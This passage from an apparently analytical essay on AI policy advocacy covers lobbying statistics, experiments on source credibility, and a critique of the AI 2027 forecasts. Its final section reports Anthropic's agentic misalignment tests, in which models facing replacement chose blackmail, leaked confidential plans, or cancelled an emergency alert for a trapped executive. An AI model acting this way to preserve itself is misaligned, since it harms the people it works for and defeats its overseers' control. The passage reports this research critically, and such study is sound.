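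British figures are similar. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) examined meetings on all subjects, and the same group's *Zoned Out* (2026) looked at data centres, which supply the computing power for AI.

| Meetings counted | Business share | Other voices |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Commission officials on AI, 2023 | 87% | 12% civil society, 1% academics |
| Members of the European Parliament on AI, 2023 | 67% | About 10% civil society |
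| UK ministers on data centres, July 2024 to June 2026 | 84% | Two community groups, no environmental groups |
| UK ministers and officials, all subjects (share of those attending) | 83% | 8% civil society, academics and unions |

The number of meetings is also growing fast. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) found 42 lobbying meetings on AI with British ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament in 2022, and almost 500 in 2025. In the second half of 2024, ministers met Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft 90 times, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*.

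The heads of several AI companies have signed warnings about extinction from AI, so you can't tell what a company talked about from its attendance at a meeting. Transparency International UK classified 103 Scottish meetings by their content. Lobbyists argued for more use of AI or more infrastructure for it in 63 per cent of the meetings, while 9 per cent, or about nine meetings, dealt with risks. For an organisation that writes about AI risk, that second figure is more useful than the share of meetings held with industry.

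The ratios don't show why companies get more meetings, and some of the gap may come from advocacy groups not asking. Firms with large lobbying teams send more requests, so a ratio of seven to one in Brussels doesn't mean that officials were seven times as willing to see them. García Martínez found that more British parliamentarians than expected accepted an invitation from a campaign they had never heard of. Several said that technology firms often lobbied them and that it was refreshing to hear about risks.

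Sorting people into sectors takes judgement too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* places Bengio and the AI critic Gary Marcus each in both academia and the technology industry. Assigning each of them to only one sector would change the totals.

Official records also omit much of the contact between lobbyists and government. British ministers do not have to declare WhatsApp messages, emails or impromptu phone calls with lobbyists, and special advisers, the political aides who often decide what a minister reads, do not have to declare their meetings at all. Industry also influences policy in ways other than meetings. Of the 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, 13 mentioned industry's advocacy, but 15 mentioned its power to set the agenda and 10 mentioned its influence over academic research.

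### Checks an author can make

The most useful check starts before publication, with a list of the decision makers the research is meant to reach. An organisation that wants a clause added to a bill might list 40 people: the committee's members, their aides and the officials drafting the text. It can then record who received a copy personally, who replied and who asked for more. If 30 receive a copy, ten reply and four ask for a briefing, a tenth of the people on the list have made some effort to learn more. That is more informative than 3,000 anonymous downloads.

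Compliments are weak evidence of interest. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians and their staff are polite and won't tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so he looks for actions, such as introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event in Parliament. To find out whether someone has read a report, an author can ask which of its proposals the minister would find hardest to accept, because a person who has seen only the press release will struggle to answer.

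Requests for briefings are better evidence when nobody prompted them, because a lawmaker who agrees to a meeting after four emails may only be giving in to persistence. An official who writes to ask about the costs in chapter three has almost certainly opened the report. Asking everyone who gets in touch how they heard of the report is also useful, because several may name the same adviser or newsletter, which the author can then use again.

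Public records can confirm some of this. DSIT (2026), then Britain's technology department, published a list of its senior officials' meetings for late 2025. In one entry, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, met Imperial College to discuss "using epi-econ models in government", which is specific enough to connect with a piece of research. Others are listed only as "Regular update meeting". *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025) describes Integrity Watch EU, a free database that covers the European Commission's lobbying meetings. Most of its tools update automatically every day, and an author can use it to see which officials handle a subject and whom they have been meeting.

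Hearings are a stricter test, because members ask their questions in public. On 13 October 2026 a House of Commons committee called Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project as a witness, according to the UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Policy heads from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were due an hour later, followed by the director of the AI Security Institute and two senior civil servants. The invitation shows that somebody on the committee or its staff had heard of Kokotajlo, though perhaps only from the news.

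The questions members put to later witnesses would reveal more. If a member asked OpenAI whether it would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, an idea from *AI 2040*, the proposal had reached at least one legislator. The member might have read it in the scenario or heard it from Kokotajlo an hour before. Transcripts from before the scenario came out would show whether members were already asking about inspectors. Any search should cover different wordings, since few politicians repeat a report's exact terms. If the source is still unclear, the author can ask the member's aide, who may well have drafted the question.

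## Judging whether the audience will trust the source

Officials usually see who published a report before they read the evidence, and the publisher's name can help or harm the report however good its argument is. Asking officials whether they trust an organisation won't reveal much, because few would admit that a publisher's name lowers their opinion of a study, and some may not realise that it does.

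Ratings of real reports don't settle the question either. If officials rate university studies above think tank studies, the reason may be that universities have a better reputation or that they do better research. An experiment can separate these explanations by giving two groups of readers the same text with different authors named on it. If a researcher divides the readers at random, the groups should be alike on average, so any difference in their ratings beyond chance must come from the name.

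### Swapped authors in Canada

Doberstein (2017), in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, ran this kind of experiment on policy analysts in the provincial government of British Columbia. They read excerpts from studies of the minimum wage and of income splitting, a tax policy for couples. The excerpts came from academics, think tanks and advocacy groups that do research, such as the Canadian Labour Congress. The analysts rated each excerpt on a four-point scale from very credible to not credible at all. For half of the analysts, Doberstein randomly switched the authors' names and left the text unchanged.

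Academic research had the most credibility, followed by think tanks and then advocacy groups. Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein's own account of the study, describes two of the author swaps. The Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had written a report on raising British Columbia's minimum wage that received the lowest average rating of all the minimum wage studies when it carried the institute's name. When analysts thought that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of their choosing a higher rating rose by nearly 300 per cent. When a paper by University of Toronto economists was attributed to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68 per cent.

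Changes in odds sound larger than the changes in people's answers. If half of the analysts would call a report credible, the odds are 1 to 1. A 300 per cent increase makes them 4 to 1, so 80 per cent would call it credible. If 80 per cent would call it credible to begin with, a 68 per cent fall in the odds reduces that share to 56 per cent. These starting points are invented, but in both examples the effect is large for a change of a few words.

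*The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) repeated the experiment in three more provincial governments and also found that analysts gave much less credit to sources they considered ideological. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2016) reports that 701 analysts took part across all four provinces, and describes a "credibility bonus" for academics and a "credibility penalty" for everyone else.

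Some of this penalty may be sensible, because an analyst learns less from each new finding if a think tank's findings always match its politics. Doberstein thinks the analysts sort studies prudently but may give too much weight to the source and too little to the content. In UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016), he worries the analysts are giving academics "a free pass", although academics also have biases and can leave unwelcome results unpublished.

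Officials also use work from sources they might rate poorly. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) found that, among the policy documents that government organisations cite, those that drew on science were more likely than others to come from a think tank, especially when the science was high-impact. The study compared think tanks with governments and intergovernmental bodies, so it doesn't contradict the Canadian results. An analyst may trust a professor more than a think tank and still cite the think tank, because it turned the professor's paper into a policy brief.

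### The same advice from friends and opponents

A reader can give a rating without having to act on it, so ratings are weak evidence of what an official would do. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024) measured action by sending a research finding to Spanish mayors and councillors and checking whether each town followed the advice that came with it.

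The finding came from an earlier trial in which small improvements to Spanish towns' Wikipedia pages, such as new photographs, raised overnight stays by 9 per cent. The advice suited the experiment because it was cheap, easy to check and within a council's power, and neither the left nor the right had a reason to oppose it.

The researchers randomly divided 5,678 municipalities into six groups of about 950. The control group received nothing. The other five received an email from the same small tourism research centre, with the same subject line. Councillors could see which institution was presenting the finding only after they opened the email. The source was a think tank or newspaper from the council's own side of politics, a think tank or newspaper from the opposite side, or a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), which has no obvious place in Spanish politics. The think tanks'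 and professor's briefs had identical text, and the newspaper articles were also identical to each other.

Reminders went out over seven months in 2022, and callers phoned town halls to mention the email. Two coders who did not know each town's group then searched the edits to the town's Wikipedia page for the recommended changes. They found these changes for 2.55 per cent of towns in the control group, which had received no advice.

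| Who presented the finding | Increase over control, in percentage points | Estimated share of towns with a recommended change | Statistically significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | – | 2.55% | – |
| Think tank, same side | 1.69 | 4.2% | Yes |
| Newspaper, same side | 1.67 | 4.2% | No, but close |
| LSE professor | 0.97 | 3.5% | No |
| Newspaper, opposite side | 0.43 | 3.0% | No |
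| Think tank, opposite side | 0.20 | 2.8% | No |

Across think tanks and newspapers combined, a sender from the council's own side raised adoption by 1.68 points, or about 66 per cent. A sender from the opposite side raised it by about 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

The 66 per cent increase is from a very small base. In a group of 950 towns, about 24 would have made a change anyway, and about 40 did so after hearing from their own side. The senders therefore had to contact about 60 towns for each additional one that acted. With the margin of error, the increase could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points. Before releasing the results, the researchers asked 84 academics to predict them. The academics expected 34 per cent of towns to act on advice from their own side and 14 per cent of the control group to make the changes unprompted. They correctly predicted which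 group would act more often but overestimated the rate for both.

Councillors opened the full brief or article equally often whoever had presented it, including their opponents. To find out whether local policymakers also believe research their opponents present, García-Hombrados and colleagues surveyed 1,600 of them about a different policy, which sounds helpful but which published research had found to be harmful. Respondents changed their minds much more when the research came from their own side or a neutral institution than when it came from the opposite side.

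In that survey, the neutral institution was as persuasive as the friendly one, but the LSE's estimated effect on Wikipedia edits was only a little over half that of a friendly think tank. The gap may be due to chance. If it is real, a friendly name does more than change beliefs, perhaps also making councillors more comfortable acting on them.

A campaign often has to win over both sides. Suppose half of a parliament shares a think tank's politics and half opposes them. On the Spanish estimates, the think tank would gain an average of 1.0 point, midway between 1.68 and 0.32, and the LSE would gain 0.97. Two partners with opposite politics would gain 1.68 if each briefed its own side. An organisation with one report to promote might therefore do better to recruit a conservative partner and a progressive one than to look for a messenger nobody dislikes.

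American evidence gives more support to using neutral sources. Jacobsen, in *How Do Different Sources of Policy Analysis Affect Policy Preferences?*, asked members of the public to choose between pairs of policies, and told some of them that research had found one option more cost-effective. Without this information, 43 per cent chose that option. Attributing the research to a nonpartisan organisation raised that share by 12 percentage points, compared with six for a liberal organisation and four for a conservative one, because people tended to ignore research from the side they disagreed with. But participants only stated a preference, moments after reading about the research, so the Spanish trial is the better guide to what officials do.

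### Differences between these cases and AI policy

The Canadian analysts were judging familiar arguments about wages and taxes. Many would have known the Fraser Institute's politics, whereas some of the British parliamentarians who met ControlAI had never heard of the group. An unknown group has no reputation to help or hurt it, so officials look for other clues. *Identifying Trustworthy Experts*, a paper on how policymakers choose public health researchers, found that politicians in particular preferred people with impressive titles from well-known institutions. One recalled feeling confident in a researcher who had "lots of letters after his name". Recommendations from trusted colleagues also mattered.

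A Spanish council could follow the advice in an afternoon and spend almost nothing. A law that limits AI development could take years, cost companies a great deal and attract organised opposition, so a minister might do nothing even if they trust the sender completely.

Suspicion of a source may also depend on nationality rather than on left and right. By mid-2026, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or losing control of AI, according to comments under *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. In the essay itself, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the head of CeSIA, relays the American policy writer Dean Ball's observation, after an AI summit in Delhi, that many people in global policy circles regard human-level AI as an American imperialist idea. A group that looks close to American AI companies could have the same problem with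 them that a conservative think tank had with a socialist mayor.

The evidence also differs. The Spanish councillors heard about a finished trial that had counted hotel stays. A forecast of what future AI systems might do gives an official much less to check, which could make its source matter more. The same words probably persuade more from some people than from others in AI policy too, but the 66 per cent and 300 per cent figures are no guide to the size of that difference.

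### Borrowing other people's names

Groups with little standing can point to people who have more. García Martínez, the ControlAI adviser, says that a policy adviser at a campaign group lacks the authority to tell a parliamentarian that AI could cause human extinction. The natural response is "How so?", and the adviser then has to prove the claim. García Martínez therefore begins with a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and shows the list of signatories. It includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bill Gates also signed, which some parliamentarians remark on.

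One in three of the lawmakers then publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, although people had initially told the group that lawmakers would never back such strong wording. The signatures probably helped, but García Martínez reports no comparison group that heard the same case without them. ControlAI could test this by showing the list at the start of a randomly chosen half of its briefings and, in the other half, only after asking for support.

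An expert's signature also lends credibility only to the statement the expert signed. The 2023 statement is a single sentence about priorities, and someone can endorse it while opposing a ban on superintelligence. A campaigner who cites Hinton's signature in support of a particular bill still has to make the case for the bill separately.

Sources that seem independent may all rely on the same person. García Martínez suggests quoting Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who said in a 2025 speech that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". Kyle was citing the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. An MP who hears about Bengio's signature, Bengio's report and Kyle's speech might count three sources, although the first two are both Bengio and Kyle was relying on his report. This matters because Segerie's case for repeating a message depends on officials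 hearing it from people who reached it independently.

Citing scientific authority can put some people off. Bergner, Desmarais and Hird (2019), in *Speaking truth in power*, worked with an American advocacy group to email its members different versions of a request to take part in making a regulation. Mentioning peer-reviewed evidence raised participation by about one percentage point among general activists but cut it by four to five points among scientific experts. The recipients were supporters deciding whether to take part, so the result is weak evidence about sceptical officials. It is still a reason to test an appeal to famous scientists separately on technical staff and on politicians.

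A group can also publish through a university. The Canadian results suggest that this would help with civil servants, provided that the university's researchers did the work. Researchers often worry that campaigning will damage their credibility, but *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), a randomised national survey, found no significant sign of this. A professor who signs an open letter about AI may therefore keep most of a professor's credibility. It is less clear that this credibility leads to action, since the LSE's letterhead did not produce a clear increase in Spain.

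### Blending in or speaking openly

Some Washington groups that worry mainly about an AI catastrophe present themselves as ordinary think tanks with broad interests, hoping to avoid controversy and attacks from hostile senators. Some lobbyists who share their worries argue that this is a mistake. A senator who believes they are ordinary think tanks has no reason to call them in an AI emergency ahead of thousands of other policy professionals, most of whom have better connections or credentials. They add that a senator who notices the misrepresentation has no reason to trust the groups.

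That argument is stronger against organizations that disguise their motives than against those that just don't advertise them. Policymakers can consult a think tank that has spent years studying chip exports because its staff know the subject, whatever they privately fear about AI. Since the Canadian analysts had a low opinion of ideological sources, the think tank has a reason not to lead with those fears.

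Advocates can take discretion very far, though. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a call for red lines on AI. They feared that officials would dismiss the whole submission if it named a risk the officials didn't believe in, so the final text named none, not even cyberattacks. CeSIA pushed the others to name the risks, hesitated for two weeks and then sent its own submission instead. CeSIA had made a similar choice itself when it took the page about risks off its website, which made it look more institutional. Segerie now thinks this was an error.

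The practical argument for openness is that officials won't defend a recommendation they don't understand. If a ministry requires companies to report AI incidents only because a respectable think tank suggested it, nobody there will have a good answer when a company complains about the cost. *AI pause governance advocacy might be net negative* adds that when policymakers ask for help understanding the problem, playing down the danger makes them less worried and more dismissive. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026), who devised ControlAI's campaign, says that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, and that groups care too much about respectability because they think the hard part is persuading people.

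ControlAI's results support part of this. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* considers the extinction message wrong for the general public, but credits ControlAI's three-person team with using it to win public support from more than a hundred parliamentarians. The message did not shut ControlAI out of Parliament, though that count leaves out anyone who declined a meeting because of what the group says.

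The main objection to open advocacy is that it costs advocates access to the meetings where officials and diplomats work out the details. Segerie accepts this even while arguing for openness. He writes that purely advocacy organisations face a "glass ceiling" in international institutions, and that CeSIA gets into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because people there consider it a serious organisation. *The invisible side of AI governance*, also from CeSIA, contrasts this insider work in ministers' offices and international forums with the press campaigns and open letters that outsiders can see. ControlAI's success with parliamentarians doesn't answer the objection, because an MP can support a campaign without asking anyone, whereas a diplomat who brings an outside expert into a closed meeting may have to justify the choice to colleagues from governments that disagree.

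Segerie argues that different groups should do different jobs, some working inside institutions and others campaigning outside them. He also thinks that frankness has fewer drawbacks than it used to, now that so many prominent people have spoken about the danger. Groups that won't name the risks themselves can invite researchers who will, as AI Safety Connect has done at events alongside international summits.

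Careful wording is another compromise. People behind one call for red lines wrote about "losing meaningful human control" and left out extinction, after feedback that officials would find that wording more concrete. The phrase describes a danger that most of the worst scenarios share, so they could use it without hiding what they feared. Leaving a worry out altogether is harder to defend. Some critics call an omission lying if it predictably leaves people with a false belief. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a discussion among people in the field, includes a participant who once made similar complaints but became more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington.

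Both sides rely mostly on anecdotes. A group could test its own case with little effort by comparing how officials respond to a meeting request that mentions extinction and one that mentions losing control of AI. The number who agree to a second meeting would be more useful than the number who accept the first, because it reflects what officials thought of the group after hearing it out.

### Suspicion about money

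Officials also ask who benefits from a warning. Some parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology bosses were exaggerating AI's power to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern and replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. These examples are persuasive because these people had something to lose by speaking. The signatures of company heads are weaker evidence, since an official can read them as either an admission that the technology is dangerous or a way of promoting it.

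After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Segerie heard "isn't it just hype?" in ministers' offices. He now concedes there that Anthropic is good at marketing and that the claims are somewhat inflated, then argues that the underlying trend is real. That concession is easier for an adviser with no ties to Anthropic than for one on its payroll, and a minister might not believe the paid adviser's argument about the trend. In the United States the suspicion has become political. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that suited it.

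Charitable money attracts similar suspicion. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics objected that a billionaire's foundation with strong views on AI's dangers was supplying staff who advised lawmakers. That December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI in the same year it received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy.

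Neither story shows that the money changed anyone's advice, and the fellowships give congressional offices specialists they could not otherwise afford. But a shared funder makes agreement between organizations look less independent. Open Philanthropy has also given Epoch AI $6 million. If a RAND report and an Epoch AI report reach the same conclusion, an official who learns of the funding may treat them as closer to one opinion than two, even if the researchers have never spoken.

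Universities have an advantage in trust, but industry money influences academic research too. Civil servants who trust professors by default may not check whether a technology company paid for a study. Think tanks get more scrutiny. Jacobsen cites investigations by the *New York Times* and the *Boston Globe* into how funders have biased think tanks' analysis as a reason voters might distrust even centrist ones.

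In a survey for Cast From Clay's *Forging the think tank narrative*, 67 per cent of Americans who knew what a think tank was wanted think tanks to be fully transparent about their finances. Seeing a list of donors might make them trust a report more, or it might give them a new reason to doubt it.

Researchers could settle this with Doberstein's method by giving each official one of four versions of a brief on AI risk that differ only in their funding statement. One would have no statement, one would name a foundation, one would name an AI company, and one would name the foundation and add that it had no say in the conclusions. The researchers would need about 385 officials for each version, or roughly 1,540 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 50 to 60 per cent in the share who call the brief credible. That is more than twice as many as took part in the four Canadian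 provinces, so several organisations would probably have to run the study together.

For now, it is safer for an organisation to name its funders in the report itself. Lobbyists look for embarrassing facts about their opponents, and undisclosed funding is among the most useful. Ministers can ask the organisation about a donor named in its report. If they first hear about the donor from a rival lobbyist, they may never speak to the organisation again.

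## Checking whether a report's claims deserve belief

A respected name on the cover doesn't make a report's claims true, and a disliked one doesn't make them false. Checking the claims themselves takes longer, but a legislator's aide or a journalist can do most of it in an afternoon without technical training. The work has five steps:

1. Sort the claims into measurements, forecasts, expert opinions, scenarios and recommendations.
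2. Follow each important citation back to whoever gathered the evidence.
3. Examine the design of any experiment, especially what the researchers compared their result with.
4. Score the authors' past forecasts.
5. Note who paid for the work and who gains if readers believe it.

Sorting comes first because each kind of claim can fail in its own way.

| Kind of claim | Example | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
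| Measurement | An AI model chose blackmail in 96% of test runs | What was the test, and what was the comparison? |
| Forecast | AI will probably replace the best AI researchers in 2027 | How have the forecasters done so far? |
| Expert opinion | AI causes about 80% of a recent speed-up in AI progress | What has the expert seen that others can't? |
| Scenario | Chinese spies steal an American company's model | Could it happen, and does the argument need it to? |
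| Recommendation | Governments should pause AI development | Does it follow from the other claims, and what would it cost? |

People who repeat a claim often change what kind of claim it is, for example by presenting an expert's guess as a "finding" in a briefing or a scene from a scenario as a "prediction" in a newspaper.

### A forecast: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains most of these kinds of claim. Its story is a scenario, and most of the details are individually unlikely. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Eli Lifland recalls that the authors gave perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to AIs adopting the particular goals they have in the story. One implausible scene is therefore weak evidence against the forecast.

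The forecast itself is in a research supplement, which estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that does the work of the company's best programmers at 30 times their speed. The most detailed examination of the forecast is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025), by a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym.

The simpler of the supplement's two models starts with METR's measurements of AI systems' "time horizon". This is how long a person would need to do the tasks that an AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The forecasters set it at 15 minutes at the start of the simulation and assumed it would double in 4.5 months. Each then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of work, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

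The forecasters gave roughly 40 per cent probability to steady doubling and about the same to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last: 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on. An endless series of these doublings would take only 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. The table shows how much this matters, counting a working month as 167 hours and leaving out the model's other adjustments, including an extra speed-up for AI that helps with research.

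| Horizon required | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| Any length, however long | No upper limit | Under 45 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which adds more than two years with steady doubling but only about eight months on the superexponential curve. A Reddit user showed how little the starting point mattered by changing it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which still gave a median date of 2035 for a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project replied that it had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way" that didn't suit arbitrary starting points, and agreed that it should explain how much the curve affected the result.

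titotal found little evidence for choosing this curve over others. METR had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two different curves to them almost equally well, and one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other reached a few months. The forecasters had also fixed the 10 per cent figure without allowing for any uncertainty in it, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

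In another test, titotal ran the model backwards. It implied that help from AI made AI progress 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate in the supplement was 3 to 30 per cent. Anyone can test a forecasting model this way without having an opinion about the future, because the test compares the model with the past.

The supplement's second model, which its authors preferred, used a date entered by each forecaster. It appeared to rest on a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but the code never used that curve. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the word after finding the forecasters' dates in one of the write-up's tables. A widely shared graph did not come from either model. Lifland told titotal that the graph was meant to give "a rough sense" of the forecast.

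Davies argues in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports* that *AI 2027* repeatedly cites reports whose evidence doesn't support its predictions. A commenter under that post agreed that this was poor practice but thought titotal's objections were much more serious. That seems right, since a weak citation for a passing detail weakens the forecast less than an unsupported curve that determines its date.

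Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised corrections, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that nobody had a better model. Other readers were divided. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal demanded too close a match with past data, and objects to the word "bad" in the title of the critique. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique but defends using imperfect models. Its author had already run the simulation with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero, because that part looked suspicious.

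titotal's critique shows that the model was weak evidence for 2027, without showing that 2027 was wrong. Since the forecasters chose the most important numbers by judgement, the dates belong under expert opinion. An official should give them about as much weight as the considered view of people who have studied the subject closely, and little extra for the simulations.

### Scoring the predictions

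In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with events. They concluded in February 2026 that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July, with more data, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent.

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
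|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this by October |
| AI agents book and order things but struggle to find regular users | Largely correct |

The coding forecast was less accurate than the small gap between the predicted and actual scores suggests. Models already scored 72 per cent when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted a gain of 13 points, but the actual gain was 2.5.

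METR's time horizons show how much a score can depend on the grader's choice of baseline. Progress on them was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which superhuman coders arrive on the scenario's schedule. The same progress was 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken graph. The authors reported both figures, but a supporter could quote the first and an opponent the second. The averaging method also matters, because counting every prediction separately, instead of grouping them by subject, raises the average pace to 75 per cent.

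The authors graded their own predictions, so it helps that they published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its result. They have also accepted public bets. They will pay Diego Basch $100 if there is no superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit will pay them $800 if judges decide that *AI 2027* was as accurate as an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, and they will pay him $100 if it was not. The sums are small, but both sides of a bet must agree in advance on what would count as being wrong.

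### Whether changing a forecast should change your trust

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which moved the date for a superhuman coder, on Lifland's median assumptions, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five added years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated. Expecting slower growth in computing power and staff added one year, accounting for the computing power that experiments need added another, and new estimates of other parameters added the last.

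The old model had a programming bug and also assumed, without its authors noticing, that improvements to AI software would not get harder to find. Both errors were in the part of the model that titotal had tested by running it backwards. The authors say that fixing the model changed their views more than anything that had happened in the world since April.

Several newspapers described this as an expert postponing the end of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticises them for comparing the old most likely year with the new median, the date by which the forecasters gave the event an even chance of happening. The two can differ by years. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and mass protests each have a 30 per cent chance of delaying AI. Each is unlikely to cause a delay, so the most likely scenario includes none. But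 if the three are independent, the chance that at least one causes a delay is 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³), which pushes the median later.

The medians moved in both directions. The table gives the dates for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029 at the start of the year, 2027 by December | 2050 |
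| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding, an earlier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

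Their main evidence was a METR investigation of Anthropic, so the next step is to follow the citation. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR then guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

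The 1.9 is a measurement, but the 80 per cent is an expert opinion that METR introduced with the words "We guess". Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, and adding that to 1 gives roughly the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. If the true acceleration were only 1.1, the same calculation would give 1.08, which would mean AI had hardly helped. METR also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

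The group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. A surprise like that can mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. Someone who fully trusted the 4 per cent should then raise it to only 25 per cent, while someone who had started at 50 per cent should go to 89 per cent. (Apart from the 4 per cent, these numbers are made up.) Lifland and colleagues had good reason to distrust their model, but the new dates depend heavily on one estimate. The other methods in the update mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, though at least one of them also uses Anthropic's figures.

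Forecasters should revise their predictions when they get new evidence, so revision alone shouldn't lower trust. Trust should depend on why they revised and whether outsiders could have predicted the change. Forecasters who know they will predict an earlier date next month should predict that date now. By that standard, a remark Kokotajlo made in December 2025 is a bad sign. He mentioned private information that pointed to earlier dates and expected his next update to move in that direction, which it did.

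In other ways the group has handled revision well. It publishes old forecasts beside new ones, separates mistakes from new evidence, and has moved its dates later even though this made its warnings less urgent. A group that asks for donations and recommends a pause gains from urgency, so the move to later dates is the best answer to suspicion about its motives. The November forecast, which appears in the same post as a call to "pause or substantially 'pace'" AI development, needs more scrutiny for such motives than the December one did.

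The same record gives little reason to rely on any single date. Over seven months, Lifland's median moved four years later, and within another year Lifland gave at least a 35 per cent chance that the same milestone would arrive before 2028. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one uncertain number in the December model could move its forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later conceded that this way of using time horizons had "huge weaknesses" and added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. An official can reasonably use the group's work as a reason to prepare for 2027, but should be wary of a policy that makes sense only if that date is right.

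### An experiment: blackmail in a simulated office

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", its term for harmful actions that an AI system chooses for itself while working on a task. The study soon became a popular example of AI's dangers and came up in Congress. In February 2026 a clip spread online of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, discussing the tests at a conference. NDTV (2026) reported that she said yes when asked whether the company's Claude model had been ready to kill someone.

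*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes tests in which researchers put 16 leading models in charge of email at a fictional company. In many versions, the researchers gave the model a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. Emails in the account showed that an executive named Kyle planned to replace the model that day and that he was having an affair. In a second test, a competitor asked the model for confidential plans. In a third, Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert.

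| Test | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
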